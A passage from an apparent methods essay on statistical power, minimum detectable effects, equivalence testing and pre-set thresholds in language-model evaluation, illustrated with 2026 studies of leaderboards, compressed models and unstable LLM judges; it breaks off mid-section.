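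When planning a study, it is easy to treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit code, based its power calculation on a pilot with 42 pairs of results. The calculation treated every pair as independent and called for 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 per group for another. The full study ran 36 tasks 13 times each. The design effects were between 2.4 and 12.4, so at worst 13 runs of a task gave little more information than one run. The paper acknowledges that its planned power no longer applies, because its tests depend on the number of tasks, and no calculation had set that number at 36.

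### How much leaderboards can resolve

A leaderboard ranks models on the same questions, often by differences of a point or less. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kotawala (2026) examines how many of those differences the benchmarks are large enough to detect. For each pair of models, Kotawala divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. If the ratio is below 1, the pair is unresolved. In the example of 33 and 17, the test has 500 questions but needs about 760, so the ratio is 0.66.

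The first data set came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It covered five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gives ten pairs of models per benchmark and 40 in total. Eleven pairs were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. Because the models answered the same questions, the median pair needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula would have required.

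The second data set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved. When Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster, the number rose to six. The table lists those six.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Questions won by each model alone | p-value | Questions needed | Needed with clustering |
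|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32 and 20 | 0.13 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 1,871 and 1,076 | below 0.001 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 1,680 and 1,454 | below 0.001 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449 and 1,439 | 0.87 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787 and 684 | 0.008 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227 and 1,200 | 0.60 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

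An "unresolved" difference can still be statistically significant. The models ranked 8 and 9 are unresolved even without clustering, but their p-value is 0.008. For a single pair, the ratio is the squared test statistic divided by 2.80², so a ratio of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio carries no more information than the p-value and doesn't overturn it. The ratio is more useful in planning, when researchers use a gap chosen beforehand instead of the observed one.

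The table also shows that a benchmark has no single MDE. The models ranked 3 and 4 are closely related and disagree on only 52 of the 12,032 questions, which gives an MDE of 0.17 points. The models ranked 5 and 6 disagree on 3,134, which gives an MDE of 1.3 points before any correction for clustering.

Clustering the questions by subject raises the number needed to separate the models ranked 4 and 5, which are 6.6 points apart, from 433 to 13,621, because the lead comes mainly from certain subjects. Even a correlation of 0.036 between questions in the same subject has a large effect when the average subject has 859 questions. By a rough calculation, the lead is still significant after the correction, with a p-value near 0.01. Whether to correct for clustering depends on the claim. The correction makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but if the claim concerns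 only these 14, the choice of subjects isn't a matter of chance. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs of models unresolved, while random groups left four, the same as no clustering.

Kotawala also describes a shortcut that can make a planned study half as large as it should be. The shortcut is to compute a sample size with a formula for unpaired data, then multiply it by 1 minus the correlation between the models' answers. This works if the formula allows for chance variation in both models' scores, but a common textbook expression allows for only one. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, that expression gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028. When the models' accuracies are close, the result is too small by a factor of almost exactly two, so anyone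 using a calculator should check whether it allows for variation in both scores.

### Effects that judges' results could not detect

The prompt-wording benchmark *JudgeSense* calculates a minimum detectable effect (MDE) for each judge on each task. The effect is how much less often a judge agrees with itself when the instructions are reworded than when the same prompt is repeated. *JudgeSense* interprets only the 87 combinations of judge and task in which the judge agreed with itself at least 90% of the time. The estimated effect was smaller than the MDE in 36 of them. These included 13 of the 20 results on which of two responses people prefer, but none of the 19 on rating a summary's coherence, where the effects were large.

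The paper calls an estimate below its MDE "uninformative rather than null". "Null" would indeed be wrong, since a small estimate from a small sample isn't evidence of a small effect, but "uninformative" is too strong. After a correction for multiple testing, 68 of the 87 results were significant, so at least 17 were both significant and below their MDE. On factual questions, for example, rewording lowered Qwen3-14B's agreement by 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.6. The width of that interval implies an MDE of about 4.7 points. The result is good evidence that rewording lowers this judge's agreement, but a poor estimate of how much.

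*JudgeSense* bases its main conclusions on averages over 25 judge models, which are themselves clustered by developer. The models come from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Grouping them by developer made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. With this grouping, the effect exceeded the paper's 2-point threshold for practical importance on only two of the four tasks, coherence and factual accuracy. It would have done so on all four if the judges had been treated as independent.

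### When there are only a few items

Below about 100 items, the normal approximation behind the MDE formula becomes unreliable. Many evaluators then use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In simulations, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every small-sample setting. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. Kotawala found the bootstrap well calibrated with 500. For these paired answers, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For the split of 33 to 17, it gives a p-value of 0.024 instead of 0.033. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

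With so few items, counting disagreements is simpler than using the formula. Under the exact test, five disagreements that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. No result with fewer than six disagreements can be significant. A significant result therefore requires a lead of at least 40 points with 15 items, or at least 10 points with 60 items.

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, applied this count to systems that check a model's answer and replace it if the check fails. Such a system can improve the score only on questions the model first got wrong. If the model made fewer than six errors, even a perfect checker cannot produce a significant improvement. In one of Sethi's own tests, the checker could correct at most four errors, so the best possible p-value was 0.125. Sethi fixed the protocol for the main experiments before any results existed,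 but without doing this count. In the main comparison, on 60 maths problems, the checkers never replaced an answer, so it could not have shown whether they work.

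## Telling "no difference" from "not enough data"

A study too small to find a difference can't show that there isn't one. If "no significant difference" meant "equally good", a team could prove any two models equal by asking so few questions that the models disagree on fewer than six. Psychologists often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one journal, and nearly all of those articles relied on a non-significant result.

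Suppose models A and B disagree on 10% of questions and B leads by 0.4 points. The 90% confidence interval for B's lead runs from −1.9 to 2.7 points with 500 questions, and from −0.3 to 1.1 with 5,000. The lead is not significant in either test, but only the larger test rules out a true lead of 2.5 points.

### The equivalence test

To show that two models are equally good for practical purposes, a team first declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference it considers too small to matter. It then runs two one-sided tests, known as TOST, each at the 5% level:

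1. Do the data reject a true difference of −*m* or lower?
2. Do the data reject a true difference of +*m* or higher?

Here *m* is the margin. The team may declare equivalence only if both answers are yes. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. If the true difference is at least *m* in either direction, the test wrongly declares equivalence at most 5% of the time. The two 5% error rates don't add to 10%, because the true difference can't be both below −*m* and above +*m*.

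With a margin of 2 points, the test of 5,000 questions shows equivalence. The test of 500 doesn't, but its result isn't evidence of a difference either. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. It requires the 95% interval to lie inside the margin, which halves the error rate to 2.5%.

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If the 500 disagreements in the larger test split 280 to 220, B leads by 1.2 points. The 95% interval, 0.3 to 2.1, excludes zero, and the 90% interval, 0.5 to 1.9, lies inside the margin. B is therefore better, but by less than the team cares about. Under the regulators' rule, the result would narrowly miss equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *Conditional equivalence testing*, propose running the ordinary test first and calling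 the result positive if the difference is significant. If the difference isn't significant, they use the equivalence test to classify the result as negative or inconclusive. They would call B's lead positive, but add that such a result needs a comment on its size.

Poor measurement makes differences harder to find, which can make it easier to declare two models equivalent. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect a difference between treatments makes them look more alike than they are. A benchmark so easy that both models answer almost everything correctly has the same effect. Some drug trials guard against this by including a third group that takes a placebo. Evaluators comparing a compressed model with the original could likewise test a deliberately damaged version, for instance one compressed much further. If the benchmark doesn't distinguish the damaged version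 from the original, a finding of equivalence on that benchmark is weak evidence that the compressed model performs as well as the original.

### What equal scores can hide

Developers of quantized models often describe them as "near-lossless", which is an equivalence claim. In August 2026, Singh examined the evidence for such claims in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Singh collected published answer records for 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same questions. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. In 1,398 comparisons, the compressed models were community versions of models from around 2023. The other 309 came from one vendor's newer releases.

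The median gap in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median disagreement rate was 12.0%. Compression made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and most of these changes cancelled out. The newer releases disagreed with their originals on fewer questions (4.8% compared with 13.7%), but their accuracy gaps were smaller in the same proportion.

In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, they still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Ties like this are more likely to happen by chance on short tests. The median disagreement rate across all 145 ties was 7.2%.

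The five-to-one ratio is partly a result of test size. If models disagree on 12% of questions and the disagreements split at random, the typical accuracy gap is about a fifth of the disagreement rate with 100 questions and about a sixteenth with 1,000. Compression also may not cause all of the disagreement. In a small side study, Singh tested one uncompressed model and changed only the test's settings, such as the prompt format. This changed whether an answer counted as correct for 21% to 46% of questions, about as many as with compression. On another set of answers, a more tolerant program for extracting the final number raised accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. The stricter program had rejected answers with a dollar sign.

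Disagreement between two models limits a test's precision, and it also means the models aren't interchangeable, even if they are equally accurate. A company that has built its product around particular answers may care more about the 12% than about the 2.2 points. An equivalence test on accuracy doesn't address that concern; a separate limit on disagreement would be needed.

Singh also ran both kinds of test on every comparison, with an equivalence margin of 2 points. Of the older models, 4.9% were equivalent to their originals and 26.5% were significantly different. Of the newer ones, 17.2% were equivalent and 6.1% were significantly different. The remaining 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons (71%) had neither result, so for most of these public records the test was too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

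### An audit of 16 claims

Singh then audited published claims under a pre-registered plan. A search of papers on compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models and vendors' documentation found 17 claims. Singh excluded one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 papers declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave numbers, but each was a measured result, such as the share of the original accuracy that the model retained. None of the 16 released answer records for the tasks behind its claim, though three did for other tasks, so outsiders can't run a paired equivalence test on any of the claims.

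Five claims could not be assessed numerically because they gave too little information or used a score that the audit's method could not handle. For the other 11, Singh applied a 2-point margin and estimated the disagreement rate from similar comparisons in the public records. Ten of the 11 tests had enough questions by that estimate. The test in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had too few.

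Most of the assessable tests were probably large enough for an equivalence test, but nobody reported one. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The sample is small, and six of the 17 candidates came from one publisher. Language models extracted the claims in two separate passes, and Singh resolved the differences between the passes without a second person checking the result.

### A winner that changed with the calibration text

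GPTQ and AWQ are two common methods for compressing a model. Both use a sample of ordinary text, called calibration text, when they reduce the precision of the model's weights. Singh tested whether the choice between them depends on which sample they get. The experiment compared the methods on four models and two benchmarks, for a total of eight comparisons. Singh made five random draws of 128 passages and gave both methods the same passages in each draw.

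The registered rule counted the ranking as unstable if the winner changed between draws in at least three of the eight comparisons, and it changed in five. A second criterion, sufficient by itself, was that one method's scores varied between draws by at least as much as the average gap between the methods. The rule required this in four comparisons, and it happened in seven.

In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74.3% on 1,000 grade-school maths problems when quantized with GPTQ and 73.7% with AWQ. The two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. With that much disagreement, the 90% interval from a single draw extends 2.2 points on each side of the measured difference, so the test could not have shown equivalence within 2 points even if the two scores had been identical.

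The rule for a changed winner is easy to satisfy when two methods are nearly equal. If a coin flip decided the winner in each of the five draws, at least one draw would disagree with the others 94% of the time. Five reversals in eight therefore don't show that calibration text has a large effect. The stronger evidence comes from MMLU, with 14,042 questions, where scores varied between draws by 5.5 to 17.5 standard errors, compared with about 2 to 3.6 on the maths problems.

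Averaging over draws makes the winner more stable. In three of the five comparisons with a reversal, the method that won on average stayed the same in more than 95% of resamples of the draws and questions. A single run of each method is a poor basis for choosing between them, and a team that declares two methods equivalent has to say whether it means their averages or any two individual runs.

### A planning formula with too little power

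For teams planning an equivalence test, Singh gives this formula for the number of questions:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

Here *d* is the disagreement rate and *m* is the margin, both as proportions. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and is meant to give 80% power, but it gives about 60%.

The figure 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and Singh's appendix correctly explains why the test is one-sided. The figure 0.842 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of rejecting, but equivalence requires both to reject. When the true difference is zero, one test fails to reject if the observed gap is, by chance, too far below zero, and the other fails if it is too far above. Each happens 20% of the time, and they can't happen together, so the procedure fails to show equivalence 40% of the time.

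For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*²

Standard treatments halve the allowed failure rate when the true difference is zero. Lakens does this in a sample-size formula, and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, does it in a formula for the cheapest design that reaches a given power. Shieh uses the full rate only when the true difference is not zero.

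The correction raises every sample size by about 39%. The table gives the corrected sizes for a margin of 2 points, using the median disagreement rates from Singh's public records and the rate from the Qwen comparison.

| Comparison | Disagreement rate | Questions by Singh's formula | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed and original, GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| Compressed and original, GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
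| Compressed and original, MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| Compressed and original, all benchmarks | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |
| GPTQ and AWQ, Qwen 7B on GSM8K | 17.7% | 2,730 | about 3,780 |

GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs the fewest questions because compressed models rarely disagree with their originals on it. GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 problems is large enough by the original formula but too small by the corrected one.

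The correction also changes one result of the audit. The GPTQ paper's test had 1,838 questions, but Singh's formula required 2,010. Because the paper didn't report its disagreement rate, Singh repeated the calculation across the middle half of the rates in comparable records. The required number ranged from 1,364 to 4,328, so Singh concluded that the verdict depended on the assumed rate. With the corrected formula, the range starts at about 1,890, so the test is too small at every rate in it. At the low end it is only about 50 questions short, and a test that is too small doesn't make the GPTQ paper's claim false.

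The other main findings don't depend on the formula. The finding that 71% of comparisons had neither result comes from tests on the actual data, and the absence of margins in the audited claims was found by reading the sources. As Lakens notes, showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, about 9% more with these settings. Singh states the reverse, which needs correcting.

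Showing equivalence takes many more questions when the true difference is not zero. With a 10% disagreement rate, a 2-point margin and no true difference, the corrected formula requires about 2,140 questions. If one model is really 1 point better, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, and the requirement rises to about 6,180. The original 0.842 is correct in that case, because only the test on the nearer side is likely to fail. A team that expects a small real difference needs to plan for the larger sample.

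### Reading all the results together

The next table combines the frozen threshold, the null, the MDE and the equivalence test. The first two rows use the earlier example of the judge that picks the second answer in 80 of 100 pairs, where people pick it in 76. The next two rows test the claim that model B beats model A. The threshold is a significant lead, and the team has set 3 points as the smallest lead worth having. The models disagree on 10% of questions.

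| Result | Invented example | Verdict | What a reader without the null or the MDE might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, outside the null's range | The threshold is 70% agreement and the judge reaches 76%. Only 0.4% of label shuffles do as well. | Supported: the judge agrees with people beyond their shared preference for the second answer | The same, but with no way to rule out that preference as the cause |
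| Passed, within the null's range | The judge reaches exactly 70%. About 16% of shuffles do as well. | Not supported | The judge agrees with people |
| Failed, with a small enough MDE | B leads by 0.5 points on 2,000 questions. The MDE is 2.0 points. | Not supported, and the data count against a lead of 3 points | A larger test might still show a worthwhile lead |
| Failed, with too large an MDE | B leads by 0.5 points on 400 questions. The MDE is 4.4 points. | Inconclusive | B is no better than A |
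| Equivalent within the margin | A compressed model trails its original by 0.3 points on 4,000 questions, with 8% disagreement. The 90% interval is −1.0 to 0.4 and the margin is 2 points. | Equivalent within 2 points | Either that the models are identical or that the test was too small to find a difference |

B leads by 0.5 points in both the third and fourth rows. With 2,000 questions, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, which excludes a 3-point lead. With 400 questions, it runs from −2.1 to 3.1, so it doesn't rule out a 3-point lead. A reader who sees only "0.5 points, not significant" can't tell these results apart, and may abandon a better model after the 400-question test or run an unnecessary second study after the 2,000-question one.

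A judge with some real skill could also score within the range of the shuffles, especially on 100 pairs, so the second row doesn't show that the judge is worthless. To treat the result as evidence against the judge, the team would need to know how often a judge worth using would score outside that range.

An MDE just below the smallest worthwhile effect isn't quite enough to support the verdict in the third row. Campbell and Gustafson warn against treating high power, calculated after the fact, as support for the null hypothesis. The largest non-significant lead is 1.96 standard errors, and its 90% interval extends another 1.645, to about 3.6 standard errors, well past the MDE of 2.8. The interval around a non-significant lead is therefore certain to exclude the smallest worthwhile effect only if the MDE is below about 78% of that effect, or 2.3 points in this example. If the MDE is larger,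 the team has to check the interval.

### A non-detection reported as inconclusive

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) is an example of the fourth row. Helzner measured how closely two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a standard theory of rational choice, in which a decision maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate, making 300 choices at each of five temperatures (settings that control how random a model's answers are). Helzner estimated a sensitivity score for each temperature, with zero meaning random choice.

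GPT-4o's sensitivity fell by about 25 units for each unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from 7 to 52. Claude's fell by 2.9, but its interval ran from a fall of 43 to a rise of 31. That range includes a fall as large as GPT-4o's, so we can't conclude that temperature affects GPT-4o's decisions but not Claude's.

Helzner calculated that the smallest slope the Claude data could have detected was about 36 units. That is 12 times the slope observed in Claude and larger than GPT-4o's, so the study could easily have missed an effect in Claude as strong as GPT-4o's. Helzner calls the result an inconclusive null, not a measured zero. A direct comparison of the two models was also inconclusive, with an 82% probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper.

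If the true slope were 36, a typical result would just meet the study's criterion of 95% probability, so results would meet it only about half the time. The MDE at 80% power is higher, at about 55, which makes the case for "inconclusive" stronger.

### Who should choose the margin

The meaning of an equivalence claim depends on its margin. Campbell and Gustafson write that a margin that is too large makes the claim meaningless, and one that is too small leaves little chance of showing equivalence. They also note that the people affected by a result rarely agree on the right size.

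A developer selling a compressed model has a reason to choose a wide margin, but its customers have to deal with the extra errors. For a service that answers a million questions a day, losing one point of accuracy means 10,000 more errors a day, and the harm depends on what the questions are about. One vendor in Singh's audit declined to set a tolerance in its documentation because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". Users do differ, but that is a better reason to publish the interval and the answer records than to leave out the margin. With the interval, a hospital that tolerates a loss of half a point and a games company that tolerates 3 points can each decide whether the model is acceptable.

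In drug development, regulators often set the margin. For most AI claims nobody does, so the people who will rely on the model are the best source, and the developer should record their answer before running the test. If no practical limit exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the team has the resources to study. This gives small studies wide margins, such as about 6.5 points with 200 questions and 10% disagreement. Lakens accepts this because stating the margin makes the weakness obvious. A buyer who might be impressed by "no significant difference" is unlikely to be impressed by "equivalent within 6.5 points".

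A team can't take the margin from its results. Singh's audit plan set a margin of 2 points, but also mentioned using a claim's own margin where the claim stated one. Singh first treated the largest difference each source had reported as its margin, which raised the number of tests judged too small from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because a measured difference is not a limit anyone had set.

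A common objection is that any margin is arbitrary. A loss of 2.1 points is not meaningfully worse than one of 1.9, and another team could defend a margin of 1 point or 3. The choice also matters because halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

But leaving out the margin doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. A team that equates "no significant difference" with "no loss" accepts whatever loss its test was too small to detect. With 10% disagreement, that loss could easily be 6 points on 200 questions or 1 point on 8,000, and readers aren't told which. If the team declares a margin, readers who find it too generous can check the interval against a stricter one. Lakens similarly argues that in research, showing equivalence within one team's margin doesn't prove that everyone would consider the remaining difference too small to matter, and that a researcher who cares about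 smaller effects can run a larger study.

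## When the frozen threshold is itself wrong

The most serious criticism of frozen thresholds is that a threshold fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A team that hasn't measured its instrument (the judge or benchmark, with its prompt, parser and server) may choose a threshold that no instrument can reach, or one that even a useless instrument will always pass. In both cases the verdict carries no information, even if the team has followed its plan exactly.

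Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes a threshold that was too easy to meet. The system was meant to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. Its acceptance test required only a minimum recall on critical cases, meaning the share of critical messages that the model labels critical. A model that labels every message critical has a recall of 100%. The worse of two configurations passed while labeling almost every merely urgent case critical. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) proposes that before a team lets a check block a release, it should at least show that the check separates the outcomes it is meant to separate. This requirement would catch such thresholds.

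An equivalence margin can be too narrow or too wide. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments in the US. A prediction passed if an equivalence test showed that it matched the human result within the margin. With a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, even a perfect prediction would have failed in 63% of comparisons because the human result was too uncertain. With a margin of 0.20, a constant guess of "no effect" passed in 72 of the 156 comparisons. GPT-4 passed in 58, and the constant guess also passed in 42 of those. The other 16 passes are better evidence for GPT-4, since uninformative noise would have produced only about 1.6 of them. The researchers could have calculated the 63% and the constant guess's 72 passes from the human data before running any model.

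### Two campaigns that never reached their question

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest account of an unreachable threshold. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model can tell from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, Qwen3.7-plus, read the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution and gave a probability that its answer was correct. Qwen3.7-plus first had to pass frozen stability tests. It failed them in two campaigns, so Zhu and Zhang never got to test their original question.

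In the first campaign, the researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements and checked whether the four solutions came out in the same order. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The plan required a median of 0.90. The result was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups fell short. (An earlier version of the test had scored −0.632, because swapping which of the letters A and B stood for "correct" tended to reverse the ranking. The researchers had since corrected for this by asking both ways and averaging.)

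In the second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. The plan required 99% of the replays to return the same complete ranking, and 78% did. Zhu and Zhang disclose that they froze part of this campaign's plan after seeing two development results, but they had fixed the replay rule before the replays began.

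The request records showed no fault, so checking only whether the software had worked would not have revealed a problem. All 3,312 calls in the first campaign's main run and all 100 replays got a reply without a retry. The parser could not read the final answer in two of the 320 solutions, and the researchers kept those two as failures. Hashes confirmed that the replayed requests matched the originals, and the provider returned the same model name every time.

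Zhu and Zhang count 52,988 attempted requests but stress that this is the audit's volume, not a sample size. The count includes 413 requests that failed in transit and whole batches that the researchers later excluded. The two verdicts are based on 31 groups and 100 replays.

### Scores closer together than the noise

The 0.400 arose even though the individual probabilities hardly moved. Their median change between repeats was 0.0067, well inside the allowed 0.03, but the four solutions' probabilities were often closer together than that. In the median group, the smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the median change, and 12 of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties.

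The smallest gap overstates the problem. The median spread from the lowest to the highest of the four probabilities was 0.0114, but that is still less than twice the typical change between repeats, so a stable ranking was unlikely even by this measure.

Zhu and Zhang's task design caused much of this. GPT-4o mini answered 78.1% of the problems correctly, and only 16.25% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the solutions to the rest could not be ranked by correctness. Rankings were fairly stable when the model saw half of each solution (a median of 0.769), but the median was zero when it saw a quarter or all of each solution. The researchers acknowledge that a judge need not fail this badly when it compares answers of clearly different quality.

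Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging more calls, with up to 500 yes-or-no judgements at each measurement point and 748,000 calls in total. This design passed the frozen threshold in 0 of 500 simulations, with a median correlation of 0.566. The result rules out this design, but not averaging in general. With 500 yes-or-no judgements, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.022, larger than the typical change of 0.0067 in the original readings. More calls cannot order an exact tie, but the 20 groups without ties could still have been enough for the median to pass.

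### Replays on the same day, on other services and on a private server

Zhu and Zhang at first attributed the 22 changed rankings to an overnight change at the provider, but new replays contradicted this. When they sent the same 100 requests in ten batches over two days, the median agreement was 80.5% between batches from the same day and 80.0% between batches from different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Agreement within a single day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing in the records identified the worst day in advance.

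They then tried four providers, and later an open model on their own server. The server ran software designed to give the same result however many requests it processes together.

| Where the judge ran | Share of identical rankings |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.740 |
| Qwen | 0.775 |
| OpenAI | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek | 0.879 |
| Own server, otherwise idle | 0.987 |
| Own server, with eight other streams of requests | 0.893 |

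(The figures for the private server leave out malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers them to 0.928 and 0.830.)

No provider came near 0.99, and even the idle private server fell slightly short. DeepSeek attaches an identifier for the deployed model version to each reply. The identifier stayed the same throughout the test, but about 12% of the rankings changed. On the private server, extra load raised the disagreement rate from 1.28% to 10.75%, so load alone can cause instability of the size seen at the four providers. But this was one model on one server, so the test doesn't show that load was the cause at the providers.

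The judge was unstable but not useless. When the researchers planted known arithmetic errors in five size ranges, it ranked the correct solution above a faulty one in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the range, where guessing would give 50%. The ranges differed mostly because they contained different kinds of error. For four of the five kinds, the judge did no better when the error was larger. A judge that always returned the solutions in the order shown would have scored 100 out of 100 on the replay test, so a replay test, like the test with identical answers, needs a companion test in which there is a real difference to find.

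### One set of replays, three results

The 100 replays also show that a team can report a higher match rate by choosing its metric afterwards. The complete ranking of ten solutions matched in 78 replays, the top choice in 95, and the order within pairs in 4,436 of 4,500 cases, or 98.6%. All three figures describe the same replies. They differ because a single swap of two neighbours changes the complete ranking but only one of its 45 pairs, and half of the 22 changed rankings had only one such swap.

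None of the three reaches 0.99, so a team looking for a pass would also have needed a lower threshold. The plan set a threshold only for the complete ranking, so the team could easily have called 95% the natural standard for top choices and met it exactly, or just reported "almost 99% agreement". Zhu and Zhang's plan ruled out such a switch, and they reported the failure.

The strictest metric isn't always the right one. If a system uses only the judge's top choice, requiring identical rankings would rule out judges that are good enough for it. A team should therefore choose a metric that measures the part of the judge's reply its later conclusion depends on.

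Zhu and Zhang recommend continuous scores over exact matches, because a tiny change in a score can flip an order. But scores can also vary without changing a verdict. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI work on websites, repeated runs of 15 cases gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.093, above the pre-registered target of 0.05, yet the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same in all 15. Verdicts are less stable when scores lie close to the cut-off, so a team has to measure its own scores to find out how stable its verdicts are.

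### Pilot, simulate, freeze

An operating characteristic is the probability that something passes a threshold, as a function of its true state. Operating characteristics are standard in industrial inspection. *Phasing out Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that manufacturers use them to set acceptance limits and to calculate the producer's risk, that a good batch is rejected, and the consumer's risk, that a bad one is accepted.

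Zhu and Zhang turn it into a procedure for AI evaluations:

1. Pilot the instrument. Send a small set of requests repeatedly, and measure how much the readings vary and how far apart the items' scores are.
2. Simulate the threshold. Describe a good instrument and a bad one, and calculate how often each would pass. Zhu and Zhang want the good one to pass at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%.
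3. Freeze the threshold only if it separates the two. Otherwise change the metric, the number of items or the number of calls per reading and simulate again, or give up the claim.

Take a rule that requires at least 99 matches in 100 replays. If the replays are independent and each matches with probability *p*, then:

P(pass) = *p*^100 + 100 × *p*^99 × (1 − *p*)

| True agreement | Probability of passing |
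|---|---|
| 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 74% |
| 0.98 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 4% |
| 0.80 | about 5 in a billion |

This rule separates an instrument at 0.995 from one at 0.95 well, but it is too lenient if 0.98 is already unacceptable, since an instrument at 0.98 passes 40% of the time. Raising the mark to 100 out of 100 would not help, because the 0.995 instrument would then pass only 61% of the time. The team needs more replays. With 340 replays and at most three mismatches allowed, the 0.995 instrument passes about 91% of the time and the 0.98 instrument about 9%.

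The last row is close to Zhu and Zhang's situation. A pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the study's volume, would have shown that neither of their thresholds was attainable. The pilot that eventually exposed the problem with the replay threshold cost about 3 yuan.

A pilot can also suggest a fix. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining several rankings of the same solutions by adding the ranks. Two such combined rankings would be identical 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. They say the threshold can be passed with five to nine calls, but by the formula above, five calls would still fail more often than not, while nine would pass more than 99% of the time. The simulation relies on the pattern of errors at one provider, so another team would need its own pilot.

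An operating characteristic can also show how often a rule reaches any decision. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses a rule that releases a change to an AI system, rejects it, or leaves the decision open, while keeping both kinds of wrong decision at or below 5%. The rule reaches a decision in only 0.6% of cases when test scores predict results in real use weakly (an R² of 0.3), and in 31% when they predict them strongly (an R² of 0.9).

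Sometimes the calculation shows that a study can't succeed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) registered an experiment that would have cost about $205, but the researchers didn't run it because a free preliminary check found nothing usable in any of six settings. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested a claim about cases where a panel of language models unanimously predicted the winner of a product test. The researchers needed about 140 such cases but expected 33, so they ruled out "confirmed" as a verdict before running the test. They reported the result as inconclusive.

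### A series of gates for extreme outputs

Two models can be equally toxic on average but differ in how extreme their worst outputs are. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used frozen thresholds to test whether the tail index, which measures how slowly scores thin out beyond a high cut-off, could distinguish models that look alike on simpler measures. Zhou ran four open models on 30,000 prompts each and scored the toxicity of their outputs with a classifier.

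A pair of models had to pass five checks before the comparison of tail indices could count:

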